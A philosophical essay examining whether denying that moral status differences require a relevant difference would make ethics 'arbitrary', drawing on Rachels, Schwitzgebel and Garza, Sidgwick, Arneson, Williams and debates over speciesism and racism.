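Hardly anyone gives up premise 1 to keep the infant's moral status above the chimpanzee's. The usual reason for keeping the premise is that ethics would otherwise be arbitrary, but people who give this reason seldom say what they mean by "arbitrary". Some things we call arbitrary are harmless, and some views that look like denials of premise 1 are compatible with it.

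### Two versions of the charge

In *Do Animals Have a Right to Liberty?*, Rachels wrote that our moral judgments are "unacceptably arbitrary" if we judge two cases differently and no relevant difference justifies this. He offered this claim as a more precise statement of the principle that we must treat like cases alike, and he mentioned how effective the principle had been against racism. Nearly forty years later, Schwitzgebel and Garza wrote that denying premise 1 "renders ethics implausibly arbitrary".

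Rachels was writing about our judgments, whereas Schwitzgebel and Garza were writing about ethics itself. A magistrate who fines one speeding driver £50 and another £500 because his mood has changed judges arbitrarily, even if there is nothing wrong with the law. But if the law itself sets a fine of £50 for some drivers and £500 for others for no reason, the law is arbitrary, though a magistrate who applies it faithfully is not.

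The adverbs differ too. "Unacceptably" is a criticism of the person who judges, and implies that she ought to stop. "Implausibly" means that ethics is unlikely to be as a view describes it, which is a reason to think the view is false. Schwitzgebel and Garza say they incline towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that people can get right or wrong, so it makes sense for them to ask what those facts are like. Someone who thought there were no moral facts could still accept what Rachels said.

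Even critics of the no-relevant-difference argument tend to accept that denying premise 1 would make ethics arbitrary. Mazarian attacks only premise 2. He applies premise 1 to any two animals as well as any two people, and gives the example of Mahdi and Mahdieh, a man and a woman whose difference in sex has no bearing on the consideration they deserve. Since such critics don't deny premise 1, we have to construct a denial to see what one would be like.

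### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

Ingram, in *Realism, Anti-Realism, and Arbitrariness in Ethics*, considers several interpretations of arbitrariness. He notes that moral realists and their opponents have both faced the accusation that they can't explain why moral choice isn't arbitrary, and he thinks the two sides often talk at cross-purposes. At least four meanings matter here. A difference in moral status might be arbitrary because:

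- nothing explains it
- nobody could justify it to the person with the lower status
- it depends on someone's will
- it is inconsistent with how we judge other cases.

A lack of explanation can be harmless. *The Problem of Arbitrary Requirements*, a paper on religious law, considers a believer who must perform four cycles of prayer in the afternoon and wonders why it isn't three. If God has a reason she doesn't know, the rule only looks arbitrary. If no sufficient reason exists, the rule really is arbitrary, but it doesn't seem to wrong anyone.

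The second meaning of "arbitrary" is closer to a complaint. In *Unwanted Arbitrariness*, Bruers (2023) calls a choice arbitrary if the person making it follows no rule, so she can't say why she chose one option over another. It is *unwanted* if at least one person can't consistently want its consequences, which Bruers treats as equivalent to having a reasonable objection. He thinks we should avoid choices that are both. Sending a burglar to prison isn't arbitrary in this sense, even though he may not want to go, because the court follows a rule. A shopper who picks one of two identical tins follows no rule, but nobody minds. Bruers also counts the objections of young children and animals, because they have preferences even if nobody can explain anything to them.

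A king who makes laws as he pleases has arbitrary power in the third sense. His laws may still be wise, since a law that depends on his will can also have good reasons behind it. He may also be consistent, for example if he always taxes red-haired men at double the normal rate.

The magistrate's fault was inconsistency. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick describes impartiality as "the negation of arbitrary inequality" and says that it cannot be right to treat two people differently if their cases are alike in all material circumstances. Yet he also thought that we rightly tolerate some inequality that has no reason behind it. A woman who has met all her obligations may give money to one of two equally needy cousins simply because she feels like it, and Sidgwick thought that people are happier when they are free to do this. Rachels was therefore right to add "unacceptably". But moral status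 consists of reasons that apply to everyone, so one person can't give it away like money.

### Clara and Dora

Suppose the universe consists of two halves that match in every detail. In each half, a forty-year-old woman is baking bread. The two women have the same thoughts and aches, and their husbands are exactly alike. We can call the women Clara and Dora to tell them apart, though they have the same name.

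Now suppose Dora counts half as much as Clara. If a stranger could save either Clara from ten minutes of pain or Dora from nineteen, he ought to help Clara, because Dora's nineteen minutes matter only as much as nine and a half of Clara's.

The example needs a strange universe because even identical twins differ in some ways, such as birth order, and someone could always claim that one of these differences was relevant. Clara and Dora don't differ in any such way. If Dora still counts for half, we can ask what makes this true.

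### A brute fact

One answer is that the difference in status is a brute fact, meaning that nothing explains it. This denies premise 1 outright. It also conflicts with supervenience, because the two women differ morally and in no other way. Someone who wanted to keep supervenience could suppose that Dora has an extra freckle. The women would then differ in a non-moral way, but if the freckle had nothing to do with Dora's lower status, premise 1 would still be false.

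The brute difference is arbitrary in the first sense by definition. It also seems impossible to justify to Dora. The stranger who leaves her in pain can't tell her that she feels less than Clara or that she has done something to deserve it, so he can only tell her that she counts for less.

A defender of brute facts might reply that many sad truths have no justification. Nobody can justify to a patient the fact that he has a fatal disease, and we don't conclude that he is healthy. But his disease need not result from anything anyone did, whereas a person's moral status partly determines what other people may do to her. Walking past Dora is something the stranger does, so she can reasonably ask him why. If the brute difference is real, he has acted correctly, but the only fact about her that he can cite in answer is her status itself. This is strange enough to make the view hard to believe,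 though the view isn't contradictory.

Nor does the difference depend on anyone's will. Inconsistency is more complicated, because facts can be uneven without contradicting one another. But someone who *judged* that Dora counts for half would have a serious problem, since all her evidence about Dora would be equally good evidence about Clara. Unless she could somehow detect moral status directly, she would be as likely to have picked the wrong woman as the right one. From her point of view, each woman would have an even chance of counting fully and an even chance of counting for half:

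½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

She should therefore give both women the same weight. So Rachels's version of the charge could be correct even if Schwitzgebel and Garza's were not. Ethics itself might contain a brute difference between Clara and Dora, but our unequal judgments about them would still be unjustified.

### Because she is Dora

Another answer is that Dora counts for half because she is Dora. This refers only to the fact that she is this woman and not that one, rather than to her looks or memories, which Clara shares.

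Being Dora is a difference between Dora and Clara, but the no-relevant-difference argument has to exclude properties that only one being can have. So someone who ranks Dora lower for being Dora denies premise 1 just as clearly as someone who believes in brute facts about moral status.

The appeal to identity is somewhat attractive because we care about particular people and not only about their qualities. A father would refuse to exchange his daughter for a perfect duplicate, even though the duplicate would be just as funny and kind. But his reason is agent-relative. Clara's father has such a reason to favour Clara, Dora's father has one to favour Dora, and a stranger has neither.

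"Because she is Dora" also explains less than it seems to. If Clara had counted for half instead, someone could just as well have said that this was because she was Clara. We would still not know why being either woman should halve the importance of someone's pain.

Bruers makes a similar point about seats on a bus. Under one possible rule, you may take a seat if a certain person, X, allows it. Anyone who follows this rule can explain why she took the seat, but the choice of X is still arbitrary. A better rule would require the permission of whoever owns the bus or has reserved the seat, since anyone could be in that position. Dora could make the same objection to a rule that mentions her by name.

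A person who follows such a rule gives Dora half weight every time, so she never departs from it. But she fails Hare's test, because she refuses to make the same judgment about Clara, who is exactly like Dora. Whether we should call her inconsistent depends on whether a moral rule may contain someone's name.

### Because God decreed it

Suppose instead that God decreed that Dora should count for half. The women would then differ, because God has made a decree about one and not the other. If such a decree can ground a difference in status, premise 1 is true.

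Mazarian describes a similar religious objection to Schwitzgebel and Garza. The objector says that a human surgeon and a very advanced robot surgeon might have the same psychology and the same place in society, yet differ in moral status because God created the human with a soul, while people built the robot. She too accepts premise 1, since she names a difference she thinks is relevant.

A decree raises the Euthyphro dilemma, named after the dialogue in which Plato has Socrates ask whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Secular Frontier's *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Part 2* (2019) applies the dilemma to divine command theory, the view that actions are obligatory because God commands them. If God's command makes an action obligatory, God's reason for commanding it can't have been that it was already obligatory. It is unclear what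 other reason God could have had, and if there was none, the command was arbitrary.

The same reasoning applies to Dora. If God gave her a lower rank because she already had a lower status, the decree doesn't explain her status, and we still need to know what does. If the decree lowered her status, God must have issued it for some other reason or for no reason.

Believers usually answer that God has other reasons. God might forbid cruelty because it hurts, for example. This is a good reply about cruelty, but it doesn't help with Dora, because anything God might notice about her is also true of Clara. The dilemma is therefore harder to escape when two people are exactly alike.

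Morton (2022) gives a more elaborate answer in *A Defense of Global Theological Voluntarism*. He distinguishes the global view, that God's actions explain *all* moral facts, from the view that they explain only some. According to Morton, the recent consensus is that only the second view can avoid making God's actions arbitrary, but he argues that the global view can avoid this equally well. If he is right, morality's dependence on God's will doesn't imply that God acts without reasons. But a reason to rank Clara above Dora would still have to be a reason to prefer one of two exactly similar women.

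God might have a reason to give one of the women a lower status but no reason to choose Dora. *The Problem of Arbitrary Requirements* uses this idea to defend religious rules. God might have a good reason to require a specific number of prayers but no reason to choose four. The paper calls such a rule merely first-order arbitrary, whereas a rule is completely arbitrary if the reasons behind it are arbitrary too. It is easy to imagine a suitable reason for the prayer rule, such as that a fixed number lets people pray together. It is much harder to imagine why God would need either woman to count for half when both could have counted fully.

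### The morally deficient deity

Schwitzgebel and Garza were inclined to call a god who ranked human beings above their artificial equals "morally deficient", and they would presumably say the same of a god who demoted Dora. Criticising a god in this way commits them to one side of the Euthyphro problem, because they could hardly criticise him by a standard he had set himself. Someone who thinks God's actions explain all moral facts would deny that there is any other standard.

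They don't argue against such a person. In a note about people who create artificial beings, they assume that gods have moral obligations to their creatures, while acknowledging that some religious traditions disagree. They think this assumption's appeal is shown by stories by Mark Twain and Stanisław Lem about creators who feel too little obligation to what they have made. The stories may well persuade readers that such creators behave badly, but a believer could say that these creators are much less than God.

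It is also unclear whether the deficient god succeeds in lowering anyone's status. When a tyrant strips a woman of her citizenship, he acts unjustly, but she does lose it. If moral status is like citizenship, Dora does count for half, and her god did something terrible. If it isn't, she still counts fully despite the decree. Mazarian takes Schwitzgebel and Garza to mean that God *cannot* give a different status to two beings who are psychologically and socially the same. This goes further than their remark, but it fits their psycho-social view. Premise 1 is true whether or not the decree works, because if it works, Dora's lower status rests on it, and if it doesn't, she has no lower status.

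### Because society decreed it

A parliament could also declare that Dora counts for half. This too would create a difference between the women. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow society more influence over moral facts than one might expect of moral realists. They suggest that these facts may depend partly on how people would react after thinking carefully, much as whether an object is brown may depend on how it looks to ordinary people in normal conditions.

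If so, different societies might settle some strange cases differently. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a creature that splits into a million people, each of whom collects unemployment benefit and votes, and then merges into one again. Societies might give such creatures different rights, and over time each society's choice might affect what its members, on careful reflection, thought right. But they do not believe that society can decide everything. They say it would be a moral disaster to create large numbers of beings as self-aware and as capable of suffering as we are, simply to torture, enslave and kill them for trivial reasons. They call this fact "implacable" and think any system that rejected it would hardly deserve the name of morality.

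On this account, careful reflection has an authority that a vote lacks. People who thought carefully about Clara and Dora would find no difference between them except the law parliament had just passed. They might notice that the law made Dora's life worse, but that would be a reason to repeal it and perhaps to compensate her.

Decrees by God and by society are arbitrary in the third sense, because they depend on someone's will. Each explains the difference, but nothing explains why the decree was about Dora, so neither God nor parliament could justify it to her. Both could be consistent if they enforced the decree every time.

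### Because she lost a coin toss

People sometimes say that something happened by chance when they mean only that nothing explains it. In that sense, if Dora has a lower status by chance, her lower status is a brute fact. But suppose that someone tossed a coin to decide which woman would count for half, and Dora lost. Losing the toss is a difference between her and Clara, so Premise 1 is true if losing a toss can ground a lower status.

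Chance can affect what people have a claim to. If two patients equally need the last dose of a drug, the doctor may toss a coin, and the winner then has a claim to the dose that the loser lacks. The loser can't complain that the doctor had no reason to prefer the other patient, because that was why she used a coin. So a result can be justifiable to the person who does worse even though no difference between the two people explains it.

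This justification depends on there being only one dose. Moral status isn't scarce in this way, since Clara and Dora could both have counted fully. Before the toss, both women had good reason to refuse it, because each stood to lose half her importance and neither stood to gain anything. Bruers discusses choices like this, where we could favour A over B, B over A, or neither. If we can favour neither without making things worse, we can avoid the arbitrary choice. Sidgwick similarly thought that when nothing people have done gives any of them a better claim, a utilitarian can accept equality as the only non-arbitrary way to distribute benefits.

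Tossing a coin would be an odd way to make people unequal, because a toss settles a dispute between two people fairly only if neither has a stronger claim. Anyone who thought the toss was fair to Clara and Dora would already be treating them as equals.

Chance more often leads to unequal treatment indirectly, by giving people different characteristics or histories. O'Day's *Some Thoughts on Joel Feinberg's Modest Proposal* discusses two people who act with the same intentions and plans, but only one of them, by bad luck, causes a death. The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that the criminal law should punish them equally, to remove an arbitrary effect of luck. Someone who wanted to punish the killer more severely could say that causing a death is a relevant difference, however it came about, without thinking that bad luck itself deserves punishment. Similarly, if a random mutation means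 that one embryo will never be able to feel anything, chance explains why it lacks that capacity, but on most views any difference in status depends on the capacity itself.

### Which denials does the charge defeat?

The four explanations of Dora's lower status compare as follows.

| Why Dora counts for half | Denies premise 1? | Unexplained? | Unjustifiable to Dora? | Depends on someone's will? | Inconsistent? |
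|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a brute fact | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, but nobody could justify judging the women unequally |
| She is Dora | Yes, if others must be able to share a relevant difference | Nothing explains why being Dora matters | Yes | No | Yes, if moral rules may not contain names |
| God or society decreed it | No, if a decree can be a relevant difference | Nothing explains why the decree was about her | Yes | Yes | No |
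| She lost a coin toss | No, if losing can be a relevant difference | Nothing about her explains why she lost | Yes, because both could have counted fully | No | No |

People who appeal to a decree or a coin toss name a difference, so they are not denying premise 1. They may be badly wrong about which differences can justify a lower status, but that is a separate mistake. The charge that denying premise 1 would make ethics arbitrary therefore applies only to people who appeal to a brute fact or to bare identity.

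Neither of these makes ethics depend on anyone's will, so the charge of arbitrariness fails in that sense. If "arbitrary" means inconsistent, the charge supports Rachels's claim about our judgments better than Schwitzgebel and Garza's claim about ethics. If it means unexplained, the charge is true of a brute difference, but only by definition, so the charge may be circular.

The charge is strongest if "arbitrary" means unjustifiable to the person with the lower status. We reached this meaning only by asking what the stranger could say to Dora, and it isn't part of the definition of a brute fact. Understood this way, the charge also counts against the appeal to identity, since the stranger could have used Clara's name just as easily.

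Brute facts would also be of little use to a critic of the no-relevant-difference argument, because its conclusion concerns only *some* possible artificial beings. To reject it, the critic needs all of them to lack full status. But if status could vary among relevantly similar beings for no reason, we would expect some artificial beings to have full status, just as Clara does. Suppose there were twenty, each relevantly like a human being and each with an independent 50% chance of full status. The chance that all twenty lacked it would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If the critic replied that manufactured beings always have a lower status because they are manufactured, she would be claiming that an artificial origin is a relevant difference, which is an objection to premise 2.

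## Does the charge of arbitrariness beg the question or apply to its authors too?

The best reason so far for accepting premise 1 is that the stranger who leaves Dora in pain has no justification to offer her. A critic might answer that this seems like a reason only because it assumes what it is supposed to prove. She might also point out that people who accept premise 1 put up with a good deal of arbitrariness in their own views.

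### Is the charge circular?

Suppose the critic asks why two beings can't differ in moral status without a relevant difference, and Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that this would make ethics arbitrary. If "arbitrary" just means "without a relevant difference", their answer only redescribes the possibility she asked about and gives her no reason to reject it.

They may not have meant the charge to prove anything. The word "arbitrary" may help a reader who has never thought about premise 1 notice that she already believes it. That is a good use of the word, but it won't persuade someone who has thought about the premise and rejects it.

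The same problem arises in the dispute over species. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer says that our habit of discounting animals' interests merely because they aren't human is parallel in important respects to racism. He opposes it with the principle that equal interests deserve equal consideration. In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) replies that Singer has not shown the habit to be a mere prejudice. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, presents Kagan's criticism as a dilemma: on one reading Singer's principle has counterexamples, and on the other his argument begs the question.

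*Slandering Speciesism* argues that moral philosophers have a strong intuition that discrimination based on biology is arbitrary. When they say they can't imagine what would justify it, they imply that they have spent years looking for a justification. According to the paper, they never looked, because they already had the intuition.

The most promising meaning of "arbitrary", that nobody could justify the difference to Dora, is still partly open to this objection. A relevant difference is by definition one that can justify a difference in status, so saying that nothing could justify Dora's lower status to her comes close to saying that she and Clara don't differ in any relevant way. It does add the moral idea that someone who is said to count for less is entitled to ask why, and that if no answer is possible even in principle, she doesn't count for less. This idea is attractive, but a critic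 could reject it, for instance because she thinks moral status is like height, which nobody has to justify to anyone. So the charge isn't empty, but it would be more persuasive with independent support.

### What is wrong with racism?

The case of racism is the obvious place to look for that support. Nearly everyone is more certain that racism is wrong than they are of any theory about why it is wrong. If racism is wrong because it is arbitrary, we should expect other arbitrary rankings to be wrong too.

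But false beliefs might instead explain what is wrong with sexism and racism. In *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, Steinbock (1978) mentions the claim that women can't benefit from education, which is false and so could never justify keeping them out of school. The same claim is true of cows and dogs, and we don't wrong them by not sending them to school. This suggests that sexists and racists are largely mistaken about the facts.

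Singer answers, in a passage Steinbock quotes, that equality doesn't depend on facts about ability. If scientists found that one group was on average slightly worse than another at some task, the pain of its members would matter as much as before. He seems to be right, so false beliefs can't be the whole explanation. But the groups in his example do differ, and the difference doesn't justify giving anyone less consideration, which shows that some differences are irrelevant. A person who believes in brute differences in status can agree, since she doesn't claim that any other difference justifies them.

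Contempt and harm explain much more of what is terrible about racism than arbitrariness does. A slaveholder who chose his slaves by lot, regardless of colour, and felt no contempt for them would still be monstrous. An employer who throws away every seventh job application chooses arbitrarily, but he is not nearly as bad as one who throws away black candidates' applications because he despises them.

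Pointing to harm isn't enough to answer a racist either, because he may admit that he causes it but think it matters less when it happens to people of another colour. We have to show that it matters just as much. Steinbock describes an argument for this by the American philosopher Richard Wasserstrom. Wasserstrom argues that we give people a right not to suffer acute pain because they all value being free of it. Black people can suffer as white people do, so if anyone has this right, everyone has it.

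Wasserstrom's argument relies on something like premise 1. If moral status could vary for no reason, black people might count for less even though they suffer as white people do and skin colour is irrelevant. Hardly anyone takes this possibility seriously. Opponents of racism reject each proposed difference and conclude that people are equal, but that conclusion wouldn't follow if people could be unequal for no reason.

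This supports premise 1 without relying on the word "arbitrary". The support is not conclusive, because someone might know directly that people of all races are equal. She could then deny premise 1 and treat each equality as a separate truth. But premise 1 explains why members of two groups always have the same status when the groups differ only in respects such as colour, which would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence.

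### Racists' reasons

Racists have mostly acted as if they needed a relevant difference too. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, describe how defenders of slavery appealed to supposed natural differences. Aristotle held that some people lacked the capacity for significant deliberation and foresight, and so needed masters. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, some defenders of slavery claimed that the races had separate origins, a theory scientists have since discredited.

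In *The Idea of Equality*, first published in 1962, Williams (2005) observes that few people who discriminate by colour defend doing so as simply their moral principle. They claim that black people are stupid or irresponsible, which would at least be the right sort of reason if it were true. He thinks a bare rule of treating people worse because of their colour is "a purely arbitrary assertion of will" rather than a peculiar moral principle. He compares it to the whim of an emperor who executes everyone whose name contains three Rs.

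Yet the emperor does have a rule that he could apply consistently. Williams himself warns that demanding a general reason for every difference in treatment is not enough, because "they are black" would meet that demand. We object to the emperor and the racist because the differences they name are irrelevant. So the comparison with racism supports the word "relevant" in premise 1 more directly than it supports the claim that there must always be a difference.

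The Prindle Institute's *Why Speciesism Is Not a Prejudice* suggests a way to show that a racist is arbitrary by his own standards. He already believes that eye colour and hair colour don't matter. If his friends and family woke up with brown skin, he probably wouldn't think that was a good enough reason to treat them differently. His rule about skin colour therefore conflicts with his other judgments, and we can point this out without assuming anything he rejects.

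We can try the same method on someone who believes that Dora counts for half and that nothing explains why. She presumably doesn't think that breaking a promise to Clara would be wrong but breaking an exactly similar promise to Dora would be fine, with nothing to explain the difference. If she expects an explanation there but not for moral status, she needs to say why. She could consistently accept brute differences throughout ethics, but few people would agree with her.

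She might instead say that she just has an intuition about Dora. Kagan offers her some support in a passage quoted in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*. He thinks that people are prejudiced when they hold a view on evidence that they wouldn't normally accept. Racists, for example, believe things about intelligence and character on evidence that falls far short of their usual standards. People who rely on a moral intuition aren't prejudiced in this way if they also trust such intuitions on other subjects. But any intuition about Dora would equally be an intuition about Clara.

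The paper offers a different defence of those who favour their own species. It argues that when equally able, informed and sincere people disagree, neither side can reasonably call the other prejudiced. It lists more than twenty philosophers whose views favour human beings. Someone who denied premise 1 would have trouble drawing up a similar list of philosophers who agree.

### Where explanations stop

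People who accept premise 1 eventually run out of explanations too. Singer can say that a pig's suffering counts because it is bad for the pig, but if someone asks why that counts, he will soon have nothing to add. BioEdge (2025) quotes Kagan as saying that it is hard to find anything but intuition to support drawing the line at sentience, the capacity to feel.

Williams raised the same difficulty in his later essay about loyalty to humanity. As Grau explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Williams asked why sentience or rationality should matter more than being human. If they count because they matter to us, being human counts for the same reason. If the claim is that they are simply better than other properties, he suspected it rested on an old belief that they are "being cheered on by the universe". Savulescu replied that someone can think suffering is bad without believing in any cosmic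 order. That seems true, but it doesn't explain why suffering is bad.

*Slandering Speciesism* says that nobody really knows of a justification for any principle this basic, in ethics or elsewhere, and that at best we can show how well such a principle fits with many of our other beliefs. Singer had argued that after thirty years without a plausible defence of favouring our own species, there probably wasn't one. The paper replies that by this standard he should also give up utilitarianism, because two hundred years after Jeremy Bentham its defenders still haven't justified the obligation to maximise the good.

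If the charge were that ethics must leave nothing unexplained, it would apply to everyone, including Schwitzgebel and Garza. But under premise 1, the principle that makes a difference relevant can be a brute fact. The critic will want to know why we should accept a brute principle but not a brute difference between Clara and Dora.

One reason to want an explanation of moral status is economy. If nothing explained it, the status of each of eight billion people would be a separate brute fact. The single principle that anyone who can suffer and reason has full status might replace nearly all of those facts.

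Economy is not enough to justify demanding a relevant difference, because scientists accept brute differences between individuals. Two uranium atoms can be exactly alike, yet one decays this afternoon and the other lasts another billion years. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing explains why that one decayed first. Sidgwick would have said that we can tolerate such accidents in physics but not in ethics, which is the claim the critic wants a reason to believe.

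A better answer is that the claim of a brute difference between Dora and Clara is no more credible than the same claim with the two swapped, since all our evidence about Dora is also evidence about Clara. The principle that suffering matters has no equally credible rival. Someone could propose that suffering does not matter, or that we should cause as much of it as we can, but anyone who has had toothache has reason to find these proposals less plausible.

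This answer also counts against some general principles. Lionel thinks that people born on a Tuesday have a higher status, and he applies this brute principle to everyone. But there is as much to be said for any other day. Similarly, a white supremacist's rule is no better than the same rule with the colours reversed. A dispute over whether suffering or rationality matters more is different because each side can point to something that distinguishes its view.

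The demand for explanations therefore has to be narrower than the word "arbitrary" suggests. We can object when someone picks one of several equally good alternatives and treats it as the truth, but not merely because she has no further reasons to give.

### Just above the line

Many people who believe in human equality have to choose among alternatives that look almost equally good. The American philosopher John Rawls held that a being is entitled to equal basic rights if it has, to at least a minimum degree, the capacities for a conception of its own good and for a sense of justice. He called meeting this minimum a *range property*. Dover is at the edge of England, but it is as fully in England as Coventry, which is near the middle. In the same way, someone who barely meets Rawls's minimum is as fully within the range as a moral genius.

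Rawls's proposal is attractive because it reconciles equal status with unequal abilities. To see its drawback, suppose we could measure the relevant capacity on a scale from 0 to 100, with the threshold at 50. The table compares this threshold view with a sliding scale, on which a being's status is proportional to its capacity.

| | Capacity | Status with a threshold of 50 | Status on a sliding scale |
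|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 49 | Lower | 49 |
| Hugo | 51 | Full | 51 |
| Iris | 90 | Full | 90 |

The threshold satisfies premise 1. Greta has a lower status than Hugo and Iris because they have reached 50 and she hasn't, and the equal status of Hugo and Iris doesn't need a difference to justify it. Yet a 2-point gap gives Greta a lower status than Hugo, even though the 39-point gap between Hugo and Iris has no effect on their status.

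Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, compares such views to a morality based on height. Suppose that tall is better than short and that everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. This is coherent, but if being taller is better, why doesn't someone seven feet tall rank above someone barely over six? Arneson makes the same objection to Rawls's appeal to a sense of justice. Some people care more about fairness than others and are better at working out what it requires, and Rawls gives no plausible reason why these differences stop mattering above the minimum.

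Arneson also complains that Rawls doesn't try to say where the minimum is. If the threshold were 48, Greta would have full status, and if it were 52, Hugo would lose his, though neither of them would have changed. A critic of premise 1 can fairly ask whether anyone could say anything much better to Greta than the stranger could say to Dora.

One way to soften the objection is to make the line thick. Beings below 40 would definitely lack full status, those above 60 would definitely have it, and those in between would have an indeterminate status. Greta and Hugo would then be in the same position. Arneson considers such a line and agrees that the difference between its two edges could be undeniably significant. But someone still has to place the edges, and differences among beings above the upper one still count for nothing. Arneson imagines a person who thinks that the gap between the most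 perceptive saint and the most unreflective villain matters as much as the gap between the villain and a being who falls just short of being a person. He asks what mistake this person has made and finds no good answer.

A threshold isn't arbitrary if something new happens there. If a wall is 50 centimetres high, a goat that can jump 51 can get over it and one that can jump 49 can't. A goat that can jump 90 also gets over, but no more so than the one that can jump 51. We might therefore look for a capacity that a being either has or lacks.

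Arneson examines the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's well-known proposal that persons differ from other beings in having second-order volitions, which are desires about which of their own desires should lead them to act. A smoker has one if she wants to act on her wish to quit rather than on her craving. Arneson then imagines two kinds of deer that are alike except that one kind, when on heat, feels a passing revulsion against its ordinary desire to graze. These deer briefly have second-order volitions, but it would be silly to call them persons and the other deer non-persons.

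He has a similar objection to the Kantian suggestion that what matters is simply being able to set an end for oneself. A creature might do this only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time decide to have lunch. It would have the capacity, but we wouldn't think of it as a person. We're impressed instead by the ability to choose sensibly among complicated alternatives, but this comes in degrees and so doesn't give us a sharp line. The capacities that would give us one seem too trivial to matter so much.

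The sliding scale avoids the problem, but Iris would then count for about 1.8 times as much as Hugo. Most people would rather accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold. Steinbock, who would give human interests extra weight, says we can reject a hierarchy based on intelligence and still use a minimum level of intelligence as a cut-off. She is right that this is consistent, but Arneson asks why the minimum should be the only level that counts.

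Singer avoids both the threshold and the hierarchy by giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. Arneson regards this as an advantage of utilitarianism. But it also means a rat's toothache matters as much as an equally painful toothache in a child, which many people find harder to accept than a threshold.

Schwitzgebel and Garza can't ignore this problem, because a threshold is the most obvious way to support their assumption that human beings in general deserve some standard degree of consideration. If they accept a threshold, their own ethics is somewhat arbitrary. They could still be right that denying premise 1 would be worse. Someone can at least tell Greta what she lacks, and a slightly greater capacity would give her full status. If Dora's lower status is a brute fact, she lacks nothing that Clara has, so nothing she could acquire would explain a higher status. But since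 they couldn't object to arbitrariness as such, they would have to argue that this kind is especially implausible.

### Lotteries and birthdays

Some arbitrary choices are not even regrettable. McMahan describes a runaway train that will kill hundreds of people unless someone diverts it onto one of two side tracks. A 20-year-old is trapped on one track and a 90-year-old on the other. Some people think it would be permissible to choose the track with the 90-year-old, who would lose less by dying. Many others believe that equality requires giving each the same chance, ideally by tossing a coin. They think the death would be wrongful if someone chose the victim by comparing the two.

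If they are right, one person dies and the other lives, though no fact about either of them justifies the difference. But the coin toss is fair only because the two already have equal status, as with the last dose of a drug.

Legal age limits are a closer parallel to Rawls's threshold. Where the voting age is eighteen, a young woman may not vote the day before her eighteenth birthday but may vote the day after, though she has hardly changed. Lawmakers have good reasons for choosing a definite age. Officials can check it easily, whereas testing everyone's maturity would be expensive and invite abuse. Lawmakers have no special reason to choose eighteen over nineteen, but they have to choose some age. The rule also treats people equally over a lifetime, because almost everyone spends some years on each side of the line.

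A legal threshold for moral consideration might be defensible in a similar way. Suppose the test of Greta's and Hugo's capacities could be wrong by five points in either direction. We could then hardly tell from scores of 49 and 51 which of them had the greater capacity, and it would be reckless to deny Greta protection on that basis. Arneson considers the more general idea that, because we are bad at measuring people's rational capacities and are often biased when we try, it may be wise to treat everyone as equal even if they aren't.

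He doubts that people believe this, since most don't value human equality merely as a useful tool. It also doesn't explain why the law should fully protect people with severe dementia, whose loss of ability is seldom in doubt. And a convenient rule about how to treat Greta doesn't establish what her moral status is. She can have a moral status without an official setting a number, and she won't cross the line on her next birthday.

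Lotteries and age limits are harmless because people have reasons for using them, even though they have no reason for the particular result. They show that not every unexplained inequality is a fault. But they don't help defend a brute difference between Clara and Dora, because there is no such reason for it.

### Differences that nobody can state

The critic might finally say that the burden of proof is on the other side. Perhaps two beings differ in status because of a relevant difference that nobody has managed to put into words. Arneson quotes Robert Nozick, who suggested that we may be wrong to expect a short list of properties to separate human beings from animals. Nozick thought the distinction sometimes lies in "their differing places in a whole intricate tapestry".

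Arneson replies that an antisemite could use the same defence. If he can't name a relevant difference between Jews and "Aryans", he could say that he sees each group against a different tapestry, too complex to describe. Arneson concedes that morality may be complicated, but he thinks we should be able to describe in plain language any difference that is supposed to justify treating beings very differently. If every attempt fails, he thinks the supposed difference may be a prejudice.

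His suspicion seems right as a rule for public life, where people have so often used vague differences to excuse cruelty. It is less secure as a claim about what exists. Most people can recognise a friend's voice at once but couldn't describe how it differs from others. A moral difference might be just as real and just as hard to describe. Diamond would say something similar about our idea of a human being.

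As with the Difference Test, a failed search is better evidence the more thorough it was. Suppose Marta begins 50 per cent confident that some relevant difference separates two groups. If she thinks the search so far had a four in five chance of finding such a difference if it existed, its failure should reduce her confidence to about 17 per cent, but only to about 44 per cent if she thinks the chance was one in five. Nozick wrote in 1983 that hardly anyone had tried to work out a theory of why species matters, so he was entitled to be patient. About fifteen years later, Arneson thought the theory had made very little progress.

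Nozick thinks there may be a difference, so his suggestion doesn't deny premise 1. But it makes the charge of arbitrariness harder to use against real people, who can nearly always say they have sensed a difference they can't describe. Nobody can say this about Clara and Dora, because the example rules it out.

*Slandering Speciesism* makes a more ambitious claim about the burden of proof. It argues that, other things being equal, a belief is more likely to be true the more widely competent people accept it. Since people everywhere have thought that being human is enough for having our moral status, it concludes that we should presume this is so, even if no one can explain why. This is a reasonable way to treat common beliefs in general, but popularity is weak evidence when the people who hold a belief benefit from it. As Clarke and Savulescu point out, most ordinary members of slave-owning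 societies would have rejected the idea that all adult human beings have equal moral status.

Premise 1 does better by this standard than the beliefs of slave-owning societies. It would have been convenient for defenders of slavery to say that slaves counted for less and that this needed no explanation, yet they went to great trouble to invent explanations. People's agreement with a principle is stronger evidence for it when the principle gets in their way. So even if the word "arbitrary" adds little, it seems fair to presume that premise 1 is true until a critic finds two beings that we confidently rank differently, and we are equally confident that no relevant difference exists between them. The infant with Tay-Sachs disease and the chimpanzee may be the closest anyone has come to such a pair, but even Curtis and Vehmas don't give up the premise over such cases.
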